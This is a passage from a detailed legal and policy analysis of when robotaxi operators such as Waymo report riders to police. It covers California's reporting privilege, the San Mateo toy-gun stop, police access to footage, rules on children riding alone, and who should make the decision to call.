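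Staff do not have unlimited power over the doors, even when their purpose is good. If a panicking rider wants to run and an agent blocks the door handle because the attacker has a knife, the agent has intentionally confined the rider, though to protect them. Under Sindle, reasonable restraint is allowed to stop someone from injuring other people, and a school bus driver has a duty to keep pupils safe. The case is a weaker basis for overruling an adult who wants to take a risk, particularly when that adult can see the street better than the agent can.

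The agent's honesty matters for the same reason. An agent who says "police are two minutes away" without having called them may only want to calm the riders, but they could rely on the lie and miss their best chance to escape. Their claim would be stronger than that of riders who waited because of an invented engine fault, since the lie about the police could persuade them that leaving was more dangerous. Riders who stay are making their own decision if the agent tells them truthfully what the cameras show and whether help is coming, and does not interfere with the door handle.

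## Who answers for what the police do after the operator's call?

The police answer for how they carry out a stop. In California, an operator that honestly reports a crime is almost immune from lawsuits over the report, even a careless one. It has less protection for what it does besides talking to the police, such as disabling the car or lying to the riders.

### How the wording of a call shapes the stop

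Officers plan a stop around what the caller tells them. Michigan Public reports that the San Mateo police spokesperson defended the high-risk stop by citing a call about "a 'firearm' being shot from a moving vehicle" and riders who might be intoxicated, though the gun turned out to be a toy.

A caller could describe the same scene by saying, "They're shooting something out of the window, and I can't tell if it's real." Officers would still have to allow for a gun, but they would also know it might be a toy. An agent who isn't sure should describe what the camera shows, such as a black object, no visible flash and riders who look about 15, before saying what it might mean.

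A caller's doubts must also reach the officers. In November 2014, a man told a 911 dispatcher in Cleveland, Ohio, that someone in a park was pointing a gun at people, but that the gun was "probably fake" and its holder probably a juvenile. The dispatcher did not pass on either detail. An officer shot and killed Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old with a toy gun, within seconds of arriving. The city later agreed to pay his family $6 million. A robotaxi operator can reduce this risk by speaking directly to the officers as well as to the dispatcher.

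If police shot a rider who was holding a toy, the rider or the family would probably sue the officers and the city first. A court would ask whether the force was reasonable given what the officers knew, so a report of gunfire would help the police defend themselves. The family might then want to sue the company that made the mistaken report.

### California's protection for people who call the police

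Section 47(b) of the Civil Code protects statements made in official proceedings, and California courts apply it to reports that ask the police to act. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Hagberg v. Calif. Fed. Bank* (2004). Lydia Hagberg tried to cash a check from the brokerage Smith Barney at her bank in Pasadena. Some of the print looked smudged, and Smith Barney wrongly told the bank that the check was invalid. A bank supervisor called the police.

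While the supervisor was still on the phone, the bank learned that the check was good. She canceled the call and told the officers she had done so as they approached Hagberg, but they detained her anyway. According to Hagberg, an officer patted her down and handcuffed her. Police released her after 20 minutes.

Hagberg sued the bank for $1.6 million. Her claims included false imprisonment, negligence and race discrimination. The court ruled for the bank because a report meant to prompt a police investigation is absolutely privileged, even if the caller was careless or malicious. The court worried that people would hesitate to call the police if a mistake could lead to a lawsuit.

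The privilege barred every injury claim except malicious prosecution. For that claim, the plaintiff must show malice, a lack of probable cause and an earlier case that ended in the plaintiff's favor. A rider whom police release without charge will therefore rarely have this claim.

The court also relied on a 1994 decision about a hotel manager who told police that a guest had been brandishing a gun in his room. The privilege applied there to the guest's claims for false imprisonment and battery. A robotaxi operator that reports a rider who seems to have a gun is in a similar position.

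A rider might argue that a common carrier must use the utmost care before reporting a passenger. That argument would probably fail if the report itself caused the harm, because a plaintiff cannot avoid the privilege by suing over the same wrong under a different legal theory. A claim that the operator trained its agents badly would be difficult for the same reason.

### Why the protection may not cover disabling the car

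The privilege protects what a caller tells the police, but not everything the caller does to help them. In *Mulder v. Pilot Air Freight* (2004), a companion case, a false imprisonment claim failed in the California Supreme Court because it rested on what the defendants had told police and not on any "noncommunicative conduct". Later that year, a California appeals court held in *Kesmodel v. Rand* that the privilege does not cover a citizen's arrest, because an arrest is conduct.

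Disabling a car looks like conduct too. The false story in San Mateo is harder to classify because it was speech, but staff told it to the riders rather than the police. In 1982 the Supreme Court refused to protect an insurer's statements to a dentist's patients, partly because they were not meant to prompt official action. Waymo could answer that its story was part of a police operation, which might bring it within the privilege but would also strengthen an argument that Waymo was acting for the government.

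### The exception for false reports

California's *Assembly Bill No. 1775* (2020) removed the privilege for a false report to the police if the caller knows it is false or acts "with reckless disregard for the truth or falsity of the report". Christine Byrd, a retired Los Angeles judge, reads the change as allowing civil claims over swatting, in which someone fakes an emergency to send armed police to another person. A rider who proves recklessness still has to prove the underlying claim, such as defamation or false imprisonment.

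Lawmakers were mainly concerned about 911 calls motivated by prejudice, and wrote that they did not intend to discourage people from reporting crimes. A court might therefore hesitate to apply the exception to an employee who sincerely believed a toy was a gun.

The law also expanded the Ralph Civil Rights Act, which protects people from violence and threats based on characteristics such as race. A knowingly or recklessly false police report made because of such a characteristic now counts as intimidation. The California Legislature barred companies from requiring customers to agree to arbitrate these claims in order to get service, though federal arbitration law may override that ban. A rider with strong evidence of a racially motivated false report might therefore get to court despite Waymo's terms.

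California's protection used to be unusually broad. In a dissent in Hagberg's case, Justice Janice Rogers Brown pointed out that most other states protected reports to police only if the caller acted in good faith. The 2020 exception brings California closer to that rule, and a caller who makes an honest mistake should be protected under either rule.

### Honest mistakes and reports generated by software

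Recklessness requires more than carelessness. In defamation law, it usually means that the speaker seriously doubted a statement and made it anyway, and courts would probably apply a similar test here. The table applies that test to four ways a toy could be reported as a gun. The answers are inferences, since no court has publicly decided a case about a robotaxi.

| How the false report happens | Does the privilege apply? |
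|---|---|
| An agent misreads the video and sincerely reports a gun | Yes, even if a more careful agent would have recognized the toy |
| An agent thinks it is probably a toy but reports a gun to get a faster response | Probably not |
| An agent passes on a software alert without checking the video | Probably, unless the agent knows that such alerts are often wrong |
| Software calls 911 without human review | Uncertain, and likely to depend on what the company knew about its errors |

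The San Mateo report seems to fit the first row. The boys had painted over the toy, and staff described details, such as recoil, that suggest they believed it was a real gun. If the agent had doubted this and left the doubt out, the case would be closer to the second row.

When a call is automated, it is unclear who made the report. The 2020 exception applies to "a person", which probably includes a company, because the California Supreme Court held in *Hassan v. Mercy American* (2003) that "any person" in another section of the Civil Code includes entities. Software cannot doubt its own report, so a court would have to examine what the company's employees knew when they allowed it to call the police.

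Error rates would be important evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a gun is visible on 5 of 500,000 weekly rides and the software detects all 5. If it also mistakes something harmless for a gun on 1 in every 10,000 other rides, it produces about 50 false alarms a week. About 10 of every 11 alerts are then wrong, even though the software is right about 99.99% of rides.

A company that knew this and let its software send police the message "a passenger has a gun" might well be reckless. It would be in a much better position if an employee checked the video first, or if the message included a warning about how often the alerts were wrong. Waymo's safety plan does not require the agent to confirm an alert on video.

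### When the operator acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, but it restrains the government, not private companies. An operator that works closely enough with the police can become a state actor, and the same limits then apply to it. Riders could then bring a federal civil rights claim against the operator, and California's privilege cannot block that claim. A rider facing criminal charges could also ask the court to exclude evidence.

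In a civil rights suit, one test is whether the company was a "willful participant in joint action" with officials, a phrase the US Supreme Court used in *Dennis v. Sparks* (1980). Calling the police does not meet that test. In *Collins v. Womancare* (1989), a federal appeals court found no joint action when a clinic's staff made citizen's arrests of protesters and officers took them into custody. A plan agreed with the police to stop a car and keep its riders there until officers are ready comes closer to joint action.

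To decide whether someone who carried out a private search acted as an agent of the government, the federal appeals court that covers California asks whether the government knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher intended to help the police or to serve some other purpose. The court set out this test in *United States v. Walther* (1981), where it treated an airline employee as a government agent. He had opened a piece of luggage hoping for a reward from federal drug agents, who had paid him for earlier information.

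If a private party searched independently of the government, police may generally examine what that party already found but need separate legal authority to search further. An operator's agent who opens the cabin video because riders are hanging out of the windows is probably acting to protect the riders and the car. Telling the police what the video shows does not turn the agent's viewing into a government search.

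What the operator does after the call may change whether it is acting with the government. In San Mateo, Waymo's staff kept watching, updated the officers, disabled the car and told the riders a false story. If officers asked for any of these steps, the riders would have a good argument that Waymo was acting with the government from then on. If Waymo chose the steps itself, the argument would be weaker, but the police spokesperson's explanation that the ruse let officers get into position would still help the riders.

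The false story mainly helped the officers. Waymo would reply that it had its own reasons to stop a car from which people seemed to be shooting, but those reasons explain disabling the car better than they explain the story.

To win, the riders would have to prove both state action and an unreasonable seizure. Police had strong grounds to stop the car because an identifiable company with live video had reported gunfire. The riders would have a better chance of challenging how officers carried out the stop, or how long it lasted after they found the toy.

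### When police seize the riders of a robotaxi

Everyone in a robotaxi is a passenger, so riders who want to challenge a police stop depend on *Brendlin v. California* (2007), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that passengers can do so. Bruce Brendlin was a passenger in a car that police stopped, and he challenged the stop to exclude evidence of drug possession. The ABA Journal's *Passenger May Challenge Traffic Stop* reports that California admitted police had no basis for the stop but argued that only the driver could challenge it.

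The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a traffic stop seizes the passenger as well as the driver, so either can challenge it. Justice David Souter reasoned that a passenger in a stopped car would think the police were in charge and that nobody could leave without their permission, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Supreme Court*. Robotaxi riders should therefore be able to challenge a stop even though they aren't driving.

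It is less clear when the seizure of a robotaxi begins. Unlike a passenger who sees flashing lights, riders who believe the car has broken down don't know that the police are in control. Under Souter's reasoning, the seizure might therefore begin only when officers appear.

But an earlier decision, *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), supports a different answer. Police had blocked a road with a truck to stop a man in a stolen car, and he crashed into it. The Supreme Court held that police seize someone when they end that person's freedom of movement by a means they intended to use. If officers asked Waymo to disable the car, the seizure may have begun when the car stopped, even though the riders did not know why. If so, police would have needed sufficient grounds by that moment and could not have relied on anything they learned later.

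In *Automated Seizures* (2019), the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh considered the legal and policy problems that would arise once police could stop cars remotely and automatically. According to the IACP Cyber Center's *Rules of the Road, Car Commandeering in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2015 report by the research organization RAND had already described a hypothetical case in which an officer forced a car to pull over when a drunk person was overriding its automated controls.

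In San Mateo, police got much the same result without controlling the car, because the company could disable it. This makes the constitutional question harder, because a police command sent directly to the car would clearly be government action, but a company that disables its own car may be acting for itself, for the police or for both.

### What if the operator fails to call, or calls too late?

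California does not appear to impose a general duty to report crime. Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, told NPR that laws already govern a "duty to report or even duty to protect" for carriers such as Waymo, but the article does not name those laws.

In Hagberg's case, the California Supreme Court discussed several laws that require certain people to report specific crimes, including rules for suspected child and elder abuse, for banks, and for school principals who discipline students over certain crimes. None of these laws is aimed at a taxi company's support staff.

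A broader rule, section 152.3 of the Penal Code, may sometimes apply. It requires anyone who reasonably believes they have observed a murder, a rape or certain forcible sexual offenses against a child under 14 to notify the police. An agent who saw such a crime on live video would probably count as having observed it, though this is an inference.

An operator is more likely to be liable in negligence for failing to call the police than for calling them. If an agent sees one passenger beating another and does nothing, the injured passenger can argue that the operator, as a carrier, should have called for help. Waymo's safety plan would support that argument because it commits staff to calling 911 in such a case. Breaking that commitment would not automatically make Waymo liable, but the passenger could use the plan as evidence of what reasonable care required.

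If a rider shot a pedestrian from the car, the pedestrian would have a harder case, because companies do not usually have to control their customers. The pedestrian could argue that Waymo was different because it could watch the rider and stop the car, but would also have to show that an earlier call would have prevented the injury.

Section 47(b) protects communications, so it would not protect an operator that stayed silent. An honest but mistaken call is therefore unlikely to cost the operator anything, while failing to call could lead to a large claim. This gives the operator a reason to call early and leaves riders to bear most of the harm from mistaken calls.

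### How police get video from a robotaxi

Police can get video in four main ways. Waymo's *Services Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated on August 25, explains when the company may disclose riders' data.

| Route | What police need | Waymo's published position |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | The company's agreement | The policy permits it to protect safety, property or rights, among other reasons |
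| Subpoena | A formal demand for evidence, without proof of probable cause | The policy permits compliance with "legal process", but Waymo does not specify when a subpoena is enough for video |
| Warrant | A judge's finding of probable cause | Waymo accepts warrants but may challenge or narrow them |
| Emergency request | A danger that cannot wait for a court | The safety exception could cover it, but the policy sets out no separate procedure |

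Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order. Its co-CEO, Tekedra Mawakana, said in November 2026 that the company considers only formal legal requests, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process*. Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops* points out that a court order can protect riders less than a warrant, because some orders do not require probable cause.

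Mawakana's statement covers requests from police. When Waymo itself reports a rider, it can volunteer what its staff see, as it did in San Mateo. Courts therefore protect riders mainly when the police contact Waymo first.

Ride-hailing companies face the same requests. Uber's *Guidelines for Law Enforcement* explains how the company handles subpoenas, court orders, warrants and emergency requests. A similar guide from Waymo would make it clearer when the police can get live cabin video without a judge's approval.

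Waymo's insistence on formal process can also frustrate police when Waymo is the victim. *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (The Phoenix Focal, 2026) reports that 43 of the 88 Waymo crashes reported to police in the Phoenix area from September 2020 through December 2024 were hit-and-runs. In a 2023 case in Chandler, someone hit a Waymo carrying two passengers and drove away. One passenger photographed the license plate, but police reports show that Waymo never provided the video that officers repeatedly requested, and the case went inactive.

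Police may also serve a warrant too late or get less from it than they hoped. In the yoga studio burglary, San Francisco police did not serve one until April 2026, after the cabin video was gone. The outside video was little help because Waymo blurs faces in it, according to Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* (2026). Cabin video will often have no sound, since Waymo's policy limits audio recording to calls with rider support and times when riders turn on the microphones.

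Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You're Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant*, citing Wired, reports that Waymo does not disclose how often it shares footage with police. Michigan Public reports that Google received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in more than 80% of cases. Those figures cover all of Google's platforms, so they can't show how many requests Waymo received or how often it complied.

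## What changes when the riders are children?

An operator has fewer safe options with a child alone in a robotaxi than with an adult. It can end an adult's trip at almost any curb, but a nine-year-old may not know the way home. California law also requires more care toward children, holds them less responsible for their mistakes and lets them cancel most contracts.

### Who may ride alone

In California, Waymo requires account holders to confirm that they are at least 18, and anyone younger must ride with an adult account holder. Read literally, this rule would prevent a 20-year-old without an account from accompanying a brother under 18.

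The rules are looser in Phoenix, where Waymo offers accounts to teenagers aged 14 to 17. A teen account is linked to a parent or guardian and lets the teenager ride without an adult, according to TechYes' *Waymo teen account phoenix*. Waymo has said that specially trained support agents help these riders and can bring in a parent. It told the San Francisco Chronicle that hundreds of Phoenix families use the accounts each week and that it wants to offer them wherever the law allows, according to Mass Transit's *CA*. In a May 2026 statement about age checks, Waymo mentioned teen accounts only in Phoenix.

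Some San Francisco parents send their children on rides alone anyway. A child riding on a parent's ordinary account is harder to protect than a teenager in Phoenix, because Waymo's records list the rider as an adult.

### The dispute before the CPUC

California's restriction comes from a 2020 CPUC decision, which orders robotaxi companies to ensure that only adults can charter their cars. Claycord (2026) reports that the decision also states that "No one under 18 may travel unaccompanied, regardless of whoever chartered the vehicle", and that the CPUC rejected Waymo's request to change this.

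The California Gig Workers Union, which represents ride-hailing drivers, announced a complaint against Waymo on March 17, 2026. SEIU 1021, an affiliated union, says Waymo has knowingly broken the conditions of its permit by carrying unaccompanied minors. The unions want financial penalties, extra requirements and a suspension of the permit.

According to CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner’s Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026), Waymo admits that unaccompanied minors have used its service, but argues that the order stops minors from chartering a car, not from riding in one. Waymo also argues that the unions cannot complain on behalf of ride-hailing drivers who themselves break CPUC rules by carrying minors.

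Waymo's reading fits the wording of the order, since a parent who books a ride is an adult chartering a car, but it is hard to reconcile with the sentence Claycord quotes. The CPUC had also taken the stricter view before the complaint. A 2025 draft of its *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules Regarding Autonomous Vehicle* describes rides by unaccompanied minors as "explicitly disallowed".

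The complaint was apparently still undecided in early December 2026. The August schedule set a possible hearing for November 19, with written arguments due December 7 and December 23. A decision would be due by late February 2027. The CPUC may never rule on the main question, because it must also decide whether the unions have shown enough harm to their members to bring the case.

A win for the unions would not produce new rules for the industry, because the CPUC makes those in a separate rulemaking. In April 2026, it asked in that rulemaking what extra qualifications, reporting and safety protocols a company should need to carry an unaccompanied minor. This suggests that it is considering replacing the ban with conditions. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's proposed decision from September, left the issue for later, and no decision on it appears to have followed.

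The questions in the draft order suggest possible conditions, including dedicated support staff for minors, background checks on remote staff who deal with them, and live trip tracking for parents. The CPUC adopted similar tracking and background-check rules for ride-hailing in 2024.

Hector Castellanos, an Uber and Lyft driver quoted in the union's press release, argued that a child in a driverless car has nobody there to protect or comfort them if something goes wrong. This objection is strong for young children but weaker for a 16-year-old who can use the support button and might otherwise ride with a stranger. Teen accounts would also give the operator the rider's age and a parent's contact details before the trip, information it lacks when a child secretly rides on an adult's account.

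### The Santa Monica ride

A Waymo ride in Santa Monica on June 19, 2026, showed the danger of leaving children alone in a moving car. Boys sat on the open window ledges as the car drove along Olympic Boulevard, and one took selfies. *Teens seen hanging out of Waymo in busy Santa Monica traffic* (Suter, 2026) reports that Rojia Shahsavani photographed them from another car. She and other drivers yelled at the boys to get back inside, but the boys ignored them.

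Shahsavani estimated in one interview that the youngest boy was about 10, and in another that he was eight or nine. She was judging from what she saw in traffic, and Waymo has not published the boys' ages.

Waymo's support staff told her they could stop the car, but it drove on. She told the Los Angeles Times that support kept saying, "It's not the right place to stop the car" (Pearl, 2026, *LA's Waymo Stunt-Riding Teens Get Account Suspended*). Suter reports that she followed the car for several blocks, while Pearl says several miles.

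Waymo told the Times that three minors were in the car, that only two sat on the ledges, and that they did so only briefly. All three reached their destination safely.

Support may have had good reasons not to stop the car at once. Hard braking can throw someone off a window ledge, and a car that stops in a busy lane may be hit from behind. But those reasons got weaker with every side street where the car might have stopped. At 25 miles per hour, a car covers a mile in less than two and a half minutes, and a boy who fell at any point during that time could have landed in front of the next car.

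Staff also had gentler options than an immediate stop, such as telling the boys through the cabin speakers to sit down, then looking for a quiet street and slowing gradually. The accounts don't make clear whether anyone spoke to the boys. Staff could also have checked the report themselves, because Waymo lets them open the live cabin video when riders hang out of windows.

The safe arrival does not show that driving on was the right decision. If a boy had fallen after the call, his family could have used the call to prove that Waymo knew about the danger and had time to act.

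### How an operator can tell that a rider is a child

Waymo checks ages at sign-up and tries to detect children in the car, but the CPUC's approval letter does not state how accurate the detection is. The table compares the main sources of information an operator could use.

| Source | How it can go wrong | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Account data | A child uses a parent's account, or a teenager lies about being 18 | Low for a stated age, higher if the company collects identity documents |
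| A question from support | A child lies, or staff interrupt an adult's ride for no reason | Low, though some riders will find it intrusive |
| Cabin cameras | Staff or software misjudge someone's age, or miss an adult outside the camera's view | High, because the company examines images of adults as well as children |
| A report from the public | The witness guesses wrong or makes a false report | Low until staff open the live video |

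Account data is the least intrusive way to check a rider's age but the easiest to get around. A parent's identity card doesn't show the age of whoever gets into the car, so stricter checks at sign-up would mostly catch teenagers who open their own accounts.

Waymo's support agents sometimes ask riders to confirm that they are over 18 and are the account holder, as they did with one adult rider in May 2026. According to Pearl, the agents don't ask to see identification, so a teenager could simply say yes. Phoning the number on the account might be a better check, since a parent answering from elsewhere would show that the rider is not the account holder.

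Cameras can help identify children whom the account data misses. Age estimates from faces are often off by several years, so they are poor at distinguishing a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. They should be much better at identifying an eight-year-old, who is also the rider most likely to need help. An operator that looked only for obviously young children would miss many older teenagers but interrupt far fewer adults.

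A camera-based age estimate works best as a reason to ask about the rider's age, because an operator that acted on the estimate alone could strand a short or young-looking adult. Even without facial recognition, age estimation means examining the faces of riders who have done nothing wrong. Deleting the estimate when the ride ends would reduce the intrusion on their privacy.

Bystanders can report what they see through the windows, as Shahsavani did. They will rarely notice a child sitting quietly in the back, so their reports mostly concern children who are already in danger.

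### What to do once a child is on board

The CPUC's letter does not describe Waymo's procedures for this situation. The best choice depends on the child's age, the place and whether anyone is in danger.

Finishing the trip is often safest for a child who is sitting calmly with a seat belt on, because the destination is probably a school or a home where somebody expects the child. An agent can stay on the line, call the account holder and deal with the broken rule afterwards. But the operator would be knowingly completing a ride that the CPUC says is not allowed, and that decision would be hard to defend if the car crashed on the way. The destination might also be wrong or unsafe, for instance if a young child has run away.

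Very young children may also be riding without a car seat or booster. California generally requires one for children under eight who are shorter than 4 feet 9 inches. If a six-year-old is riding without one, a short drive to a safe stopping place is easier to justify than a long trip across town.

Stopping the car makes sense when a child is doing something dangerous, such as climbing out of a window, but the place where it stops can also be dangerous. A parking lot outside an open store is better than a dark street, and staff should keep talking to the child so that the child does not wander into traffic.

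Asking the child to get out is usually the worst choice. It ends the rule violation but may leave a child alone at the roadside, perhaps without a working phone. Carriers have to let passengers off somewhere reasonably safe, and a place that is safe enough for an adult may not be safe for a child. A 17-year-old two blocks from home might reasonably choose to walk, but an operator should not protect its permit by making a ten-year-old walk.

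**Waiting for a parent** returns the child to a responsible adult. The car can wait at a safe stop or, if the parent agrees, take the child home. But the parent may be an hour away or may not answer, and if the child opened the account, the phone number on it could be the child's own. An agent also needs to check that the right adult has arrived, or the operator could hand the child to a stranger.

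Staff might want to keep a young child from opening the door onto a busy road. The *Sindle* school bus ruling suggests that a court would accept brief, reasonable restraint for safety. Locking in a calm 16-year-old who wants to leave would be much harder to defend. Staff should tell a child, truthfully and simply, that the car has stopped, a parent is coming, and it is safer to wait inside.

Calling the police is appropriate if the child is in immediate danger or seems to be missing, or if no parent can be reached. The agent should give the child's apparent age first and say clearly whether the call is a request for help or a report of a crime, so that a call about a lost child doesn't lead to a high-risk stop. In San Mateo, police said they learned only after such a stop that the riders were minors.

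If police suspect a crime, California generally requires them to let anyone under 18 consult a lawyer before being questioned in custody. A separate rule bars officers from using deception in such an interrogation. That rule would probably not have covered the false story about car trouble in San Mateo, because Waymo's staff told it before officers had questioned anyone.

### What care the law requires, and what happens when a child breaks the rules

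Under California's standard jury instructions, adults must anticipate the ordinary behavior of children and be more careful with them than with other adults. A robotaxi operator probably already owes paying riders the utmost care, so a child's age mainly changes which precautions the operator must take. The operator's agent might reasonably trust an adult to sit down after one warning, but should expect a ten-year-old to climb back onto the window ledge.

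Waymo could argue that a child who broke the age rule was never a proper passenger, so the company did not owe the child the higher duty of care that carriers owe passengers. Even if a court agreed, Waymo would still owe ordinary care. The argument would be weak if staff had noticed the child and let the ride continue.

An injured child's family could try to use the CPUC's rule against Waymo. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a company that breaks a safety law can be presumed negligent if the violation caused the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. A child who fell from a window because no adult was there to intervene might meet that test. A child hurt when another driver ran a red light probably would not, because an accompanying adult could not have prevented the crash. The family would also have to overcome Waymo's argument that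 the CPUC order covers only who charters the car.

Yahoudai cites section 21712 of the Vehicle Code as another possible basis. The section prohibits people from riding on parts of a vehicle not meant for passengers, and drivers from knowingly allowing it. It is unclear who would count as a robotaxi's driver under this section.

A child's own carelessness can reduce the compensation, but jurors judge it by what a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience would have done. California treats children under five as incapable of negligence. Suppose two boys, aged 15 and nine, fall from a car during the same stunt and each has $100,000 in losses. If a jury puts 40% of the fault on the older boy and only 10% on the younger, because he was less able to understand the risk, the older boy recovers $60,000 and the younger recovers $90,000.

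A parent's decision to put the child in the car does not count as the child's own fault, but under Proposition 51 it could still reduce what the operator pays for pain and distress.

Children also get more time to sue. The two-year limit for most injury claims generally does not start until they turn 18, so a 15-year-old who is hurt could usually wait until just before turning 20 to file, though the cabin video may be gone long before then.

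### Can a child cancel Waymo's terms?

Section 6710 of California's Family Code lets a minor cancel ("disaffirm") most contracts before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. Exceptions include some contracts for necessities, but an ordinary taxi ride is unlikely to qualify.

A 16-year-old who opened a Waymo account could probably cancel the terms, including the arbitration clause and the limits on liability, and sue in court. California courts have traditionally allowed minors to cancel contracts even after lying about their age. In *Coughenour v. Del Taco* (2020), a California appeals court let a former restaurant worker cancel an arbitration agreement she had signed at 16. Filing her lawsuit was enough to cancel it, even though she had kept working there for several months after turning 18.

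Even if the contract is canceled, a teenager who slashes a seat, for example, is still responsible for the damage, because that liability does not depend on the terms of service.

The result may be different when a parent agrees to the terms. California courts have enforced some releases and arbitration agreements that parents signed for their children. A teen account with properly written terms could therefore protect the operator better than one that a teenager opened by lying. If a child secretly rides on a parent's account, it is less clear that the parent agreed to anything on the child's behalf.

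### When parents pay, and who must tell them

Section 1714.1 of the Civil Code makes a parent or guardian with custody and control of a child liable for the child's willful misconduct if it injures someone else or damages their property. Yahoudai gives the 2026 limit on this liability as $56,400. For injuries to people, the parent or guardian is liable only for medical, dental and hospital costs, up to that limit.

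If a boy deliberately fired a toy gun from a robotaxi and hurt a cyclist, the cyclist could use this section to recover hospital bills from his parents, but not compensation for pain. Waymo could use it to recover the cost of a seat that a child slashed. The section would not apply if a child hurt only himself by climbing out of the window, or broke a screen by accident.

Parents can also be liable for their own carelessness, and section 1714.1 does not cap that liability. A parent who sends a teenager to school in a robotaxi may have acted reasonably, even if the ride breaks Waymo's rules. Sending a five-year-old alone would be much harder to defend. California also restricts leaving a child aged six or younger in a vehicle without someone at least 12 years old, including when the engine is running. How that law applies to a child traveling in an electric robotaxi is untested.

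Taxi companies that find a child riding alone do not appear to have a general duty under California law to notify the parents. But under section 627 of the Welfare and Institutions Code, a police officer who takes a minor to juvenile hall or another place of confinement must immediately try to notify a parent, guardian or responsible relative.

Taking proper care of a child may still require the operator to call a parent. If an agent has the parent's number and knows that a nine-year-old is alone but doesn't call, a jury could easily find that careless. If the child says a parent is the danger, the agent should be more cautious about calling that parent, and it may be right to call the police or child protective services first.

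## Who should decide that a rider's conduct calls for the police?

A trained employee who follows published rules is probably the best person to decide when to report a rider. Holding the rider is a separate step, and the case for leaving it to the police is much stronger. California's recent laws mostly help police and firefighters reach the operator, but they leave the operator to decide when to report riders and what to tell them.

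### The operator's combined roles

A robotaxi operator can do several jobs that usually belong to different people. It writes the rules of conduct, watches the rider on camera, decides whether the rider has broken a rule and stops the car for the police. It can then close the rider's account, and it keeps the video that might show whether the operator made a mistake.

When a police officer detains someone, a prosecutor and a judge may later check whether the officer had good grounds. Nobody outside the company routinely checks an operator's decision to report or hold a rider. The operator also has its own interests, such as protecting its cars and avoiding blame for a crime it could have reported.

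Taxi drivers, though, have always combined most of these roles. A driver sets the rules in the cab, watches passengers in the mirror, and can make them get out or call the police without asking anyone's permission. Whether a driver or a robotaxi operator makes the call, officers decide whether to make an arrest and courts decide guilt. These points are a good defense of operators watching riders and reporting them.

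In *When Robotaxis Call the Cops*, the technology commentator Lauren Weinstein (2026) argues that a taxi driver would probably have told the San Mateo teenagers to "knock it off" and made them get out if they carried on. Weinstein doubts that a driver would have invented a breakdown, secretly called the police and waited with the teenagers in a parking lot.

Weinstein accepts that an operator has fewer options without a driver in the car, but Waymo's staff could have warned the boys through the cabin speakers. The comparison with a human driver also depends on whether the driver would have recognized the toy. A driver might have noticed that it didn't sound like a gun, but one who thought it was real would probably have kept quiet and tried to get away.

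A taxi driver's poor judgment affects the passengers in one cab, while Waymo's policy applies to every ride, but Waymo can also correct a bad policy everywhere at once. Weinstein also worries that future authorities or hackers could abuse the power to divert riders, perhaps on a mass scale. A taxi driver can refuse an improper order, but a fleet that can be diverted remotely needs some other safeguard.

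### Where experts, police and companies stand

Michigan Public reports that security expert Bruce Schneier believes Waymo has a compelling interest in protecting its vehicles. He thinks some supervision makes sense and points out that Uber cars often have a camera recording the back seat. As an example, he said that someone would tell people having sex in a taxi to stop. That example supports a warning more than a call to the police. Schneier (2025) had earlier predicted, in *Self-Driving Car Video Footage*, continuing debate over the rules for using and reusing such video.

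MIT professor Alessandro Acquisti accepts that carriers may have duties to report crime or protect people. He objects to companies using those duties as a pretext for "blanket, indiscriminate accumulation of identifiable data". He also doubts that riders give informed consent, because companies probably don't tell them everything they will do with the data.

Acquisti goes further and challenges the idea that anyone has to monitor riders at all, since privacy-preserving technologies exist. A car could, for example, keep its video on board and send nothing to staff until a rider asks for help. That would protect most riders' privacy, but staff would miss an assault if the victim couldn't reach the help button.

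Irina Raicu, an internet ethics expert, considers the privacy questions an ethical gray area. Riders are less likely to notice the recording devices in a robotaxi than a camera pushed in their faces. She said the San Mateo police's Facebook post may leave riders wondering what triggers a police call. She thinks companies still have time to change the design.

The San Mateo police called the detention "wholly appropriate", given the call they had received. Petrow-Cohen reports that the department also warned that toy guns pose real dangers, "especially to an untrained eye". These are good reasons for officers to take the report seriously, but they don't show whether staff should have lied to the riders, or whether Waymo should call the police when it sees only drinking.

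No major civil liberties group appears to have taken a public position on the San Mateo call. TechSpot's *Robotaxis are quietly recording everything, and police are using the footage* describes a broader objection from privacy advocates. They argue that surveillance systems such as video doorbells and license plate readers make mass observation seem normal, often without public oversight or meaningful consent, and that robotaxi video adds to it.

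Operators might oppose a detailed notice to riders about police calls with arguments similar to those they made in a dispute over vehicle design. In the CPUC's rulemaking, Waymo, Zoox and Volkswagen opposed any extra notice and consent requirements for vehicles built without driver controls, according to Baker. Tesla supported telling riders in advance but opposed requiring their active consent.

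### Five ways to make the decision

The entries in this table are judgments, because nobody has published error rates for these arrangements in robotaxis.

| Who decides | Speed | Likely errors | Accountability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Almost immediate | The same mistake can recur across the fleet | Police have no human witness to question | Software examines every ride |
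| Remote staff using their own judgment | Seconds to minutes | Agents may disagree or show bias | Records exist, but there is no public standard | Staff see some cabins |
| Remote staff following published thresholds | Seconds to minutes | More consistent, but unusual cases may not fit | Outsiders can compare decisions with the rule | Staff see some cabins, within stated limits |
| A 911 dispatcher who sees the video | Probably slower | The dispatcher may catch a mistake by staff | A public agency shares responsibility | The government sees inside the cabin |
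| Riders using emergency controls | Immediate if a rider can act | Riders may panic, play pranks or be unable to call | The rider answers for a false report | No monitoring needed |

Software works best when it alerts a person to look. Even a very accurate gun detector can produce mostly false alarms when guns are rare, as the earlier example showed. Human review can still lead to false reports, though. FindLaw attributes the mistaken San Mateo report to an employee watching live video.

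Waymo's current arrangement falls between discretion and a fixed rule, because its rule on calling 911 leaves the threshold vague. A published threshold could divide the cases by danger:

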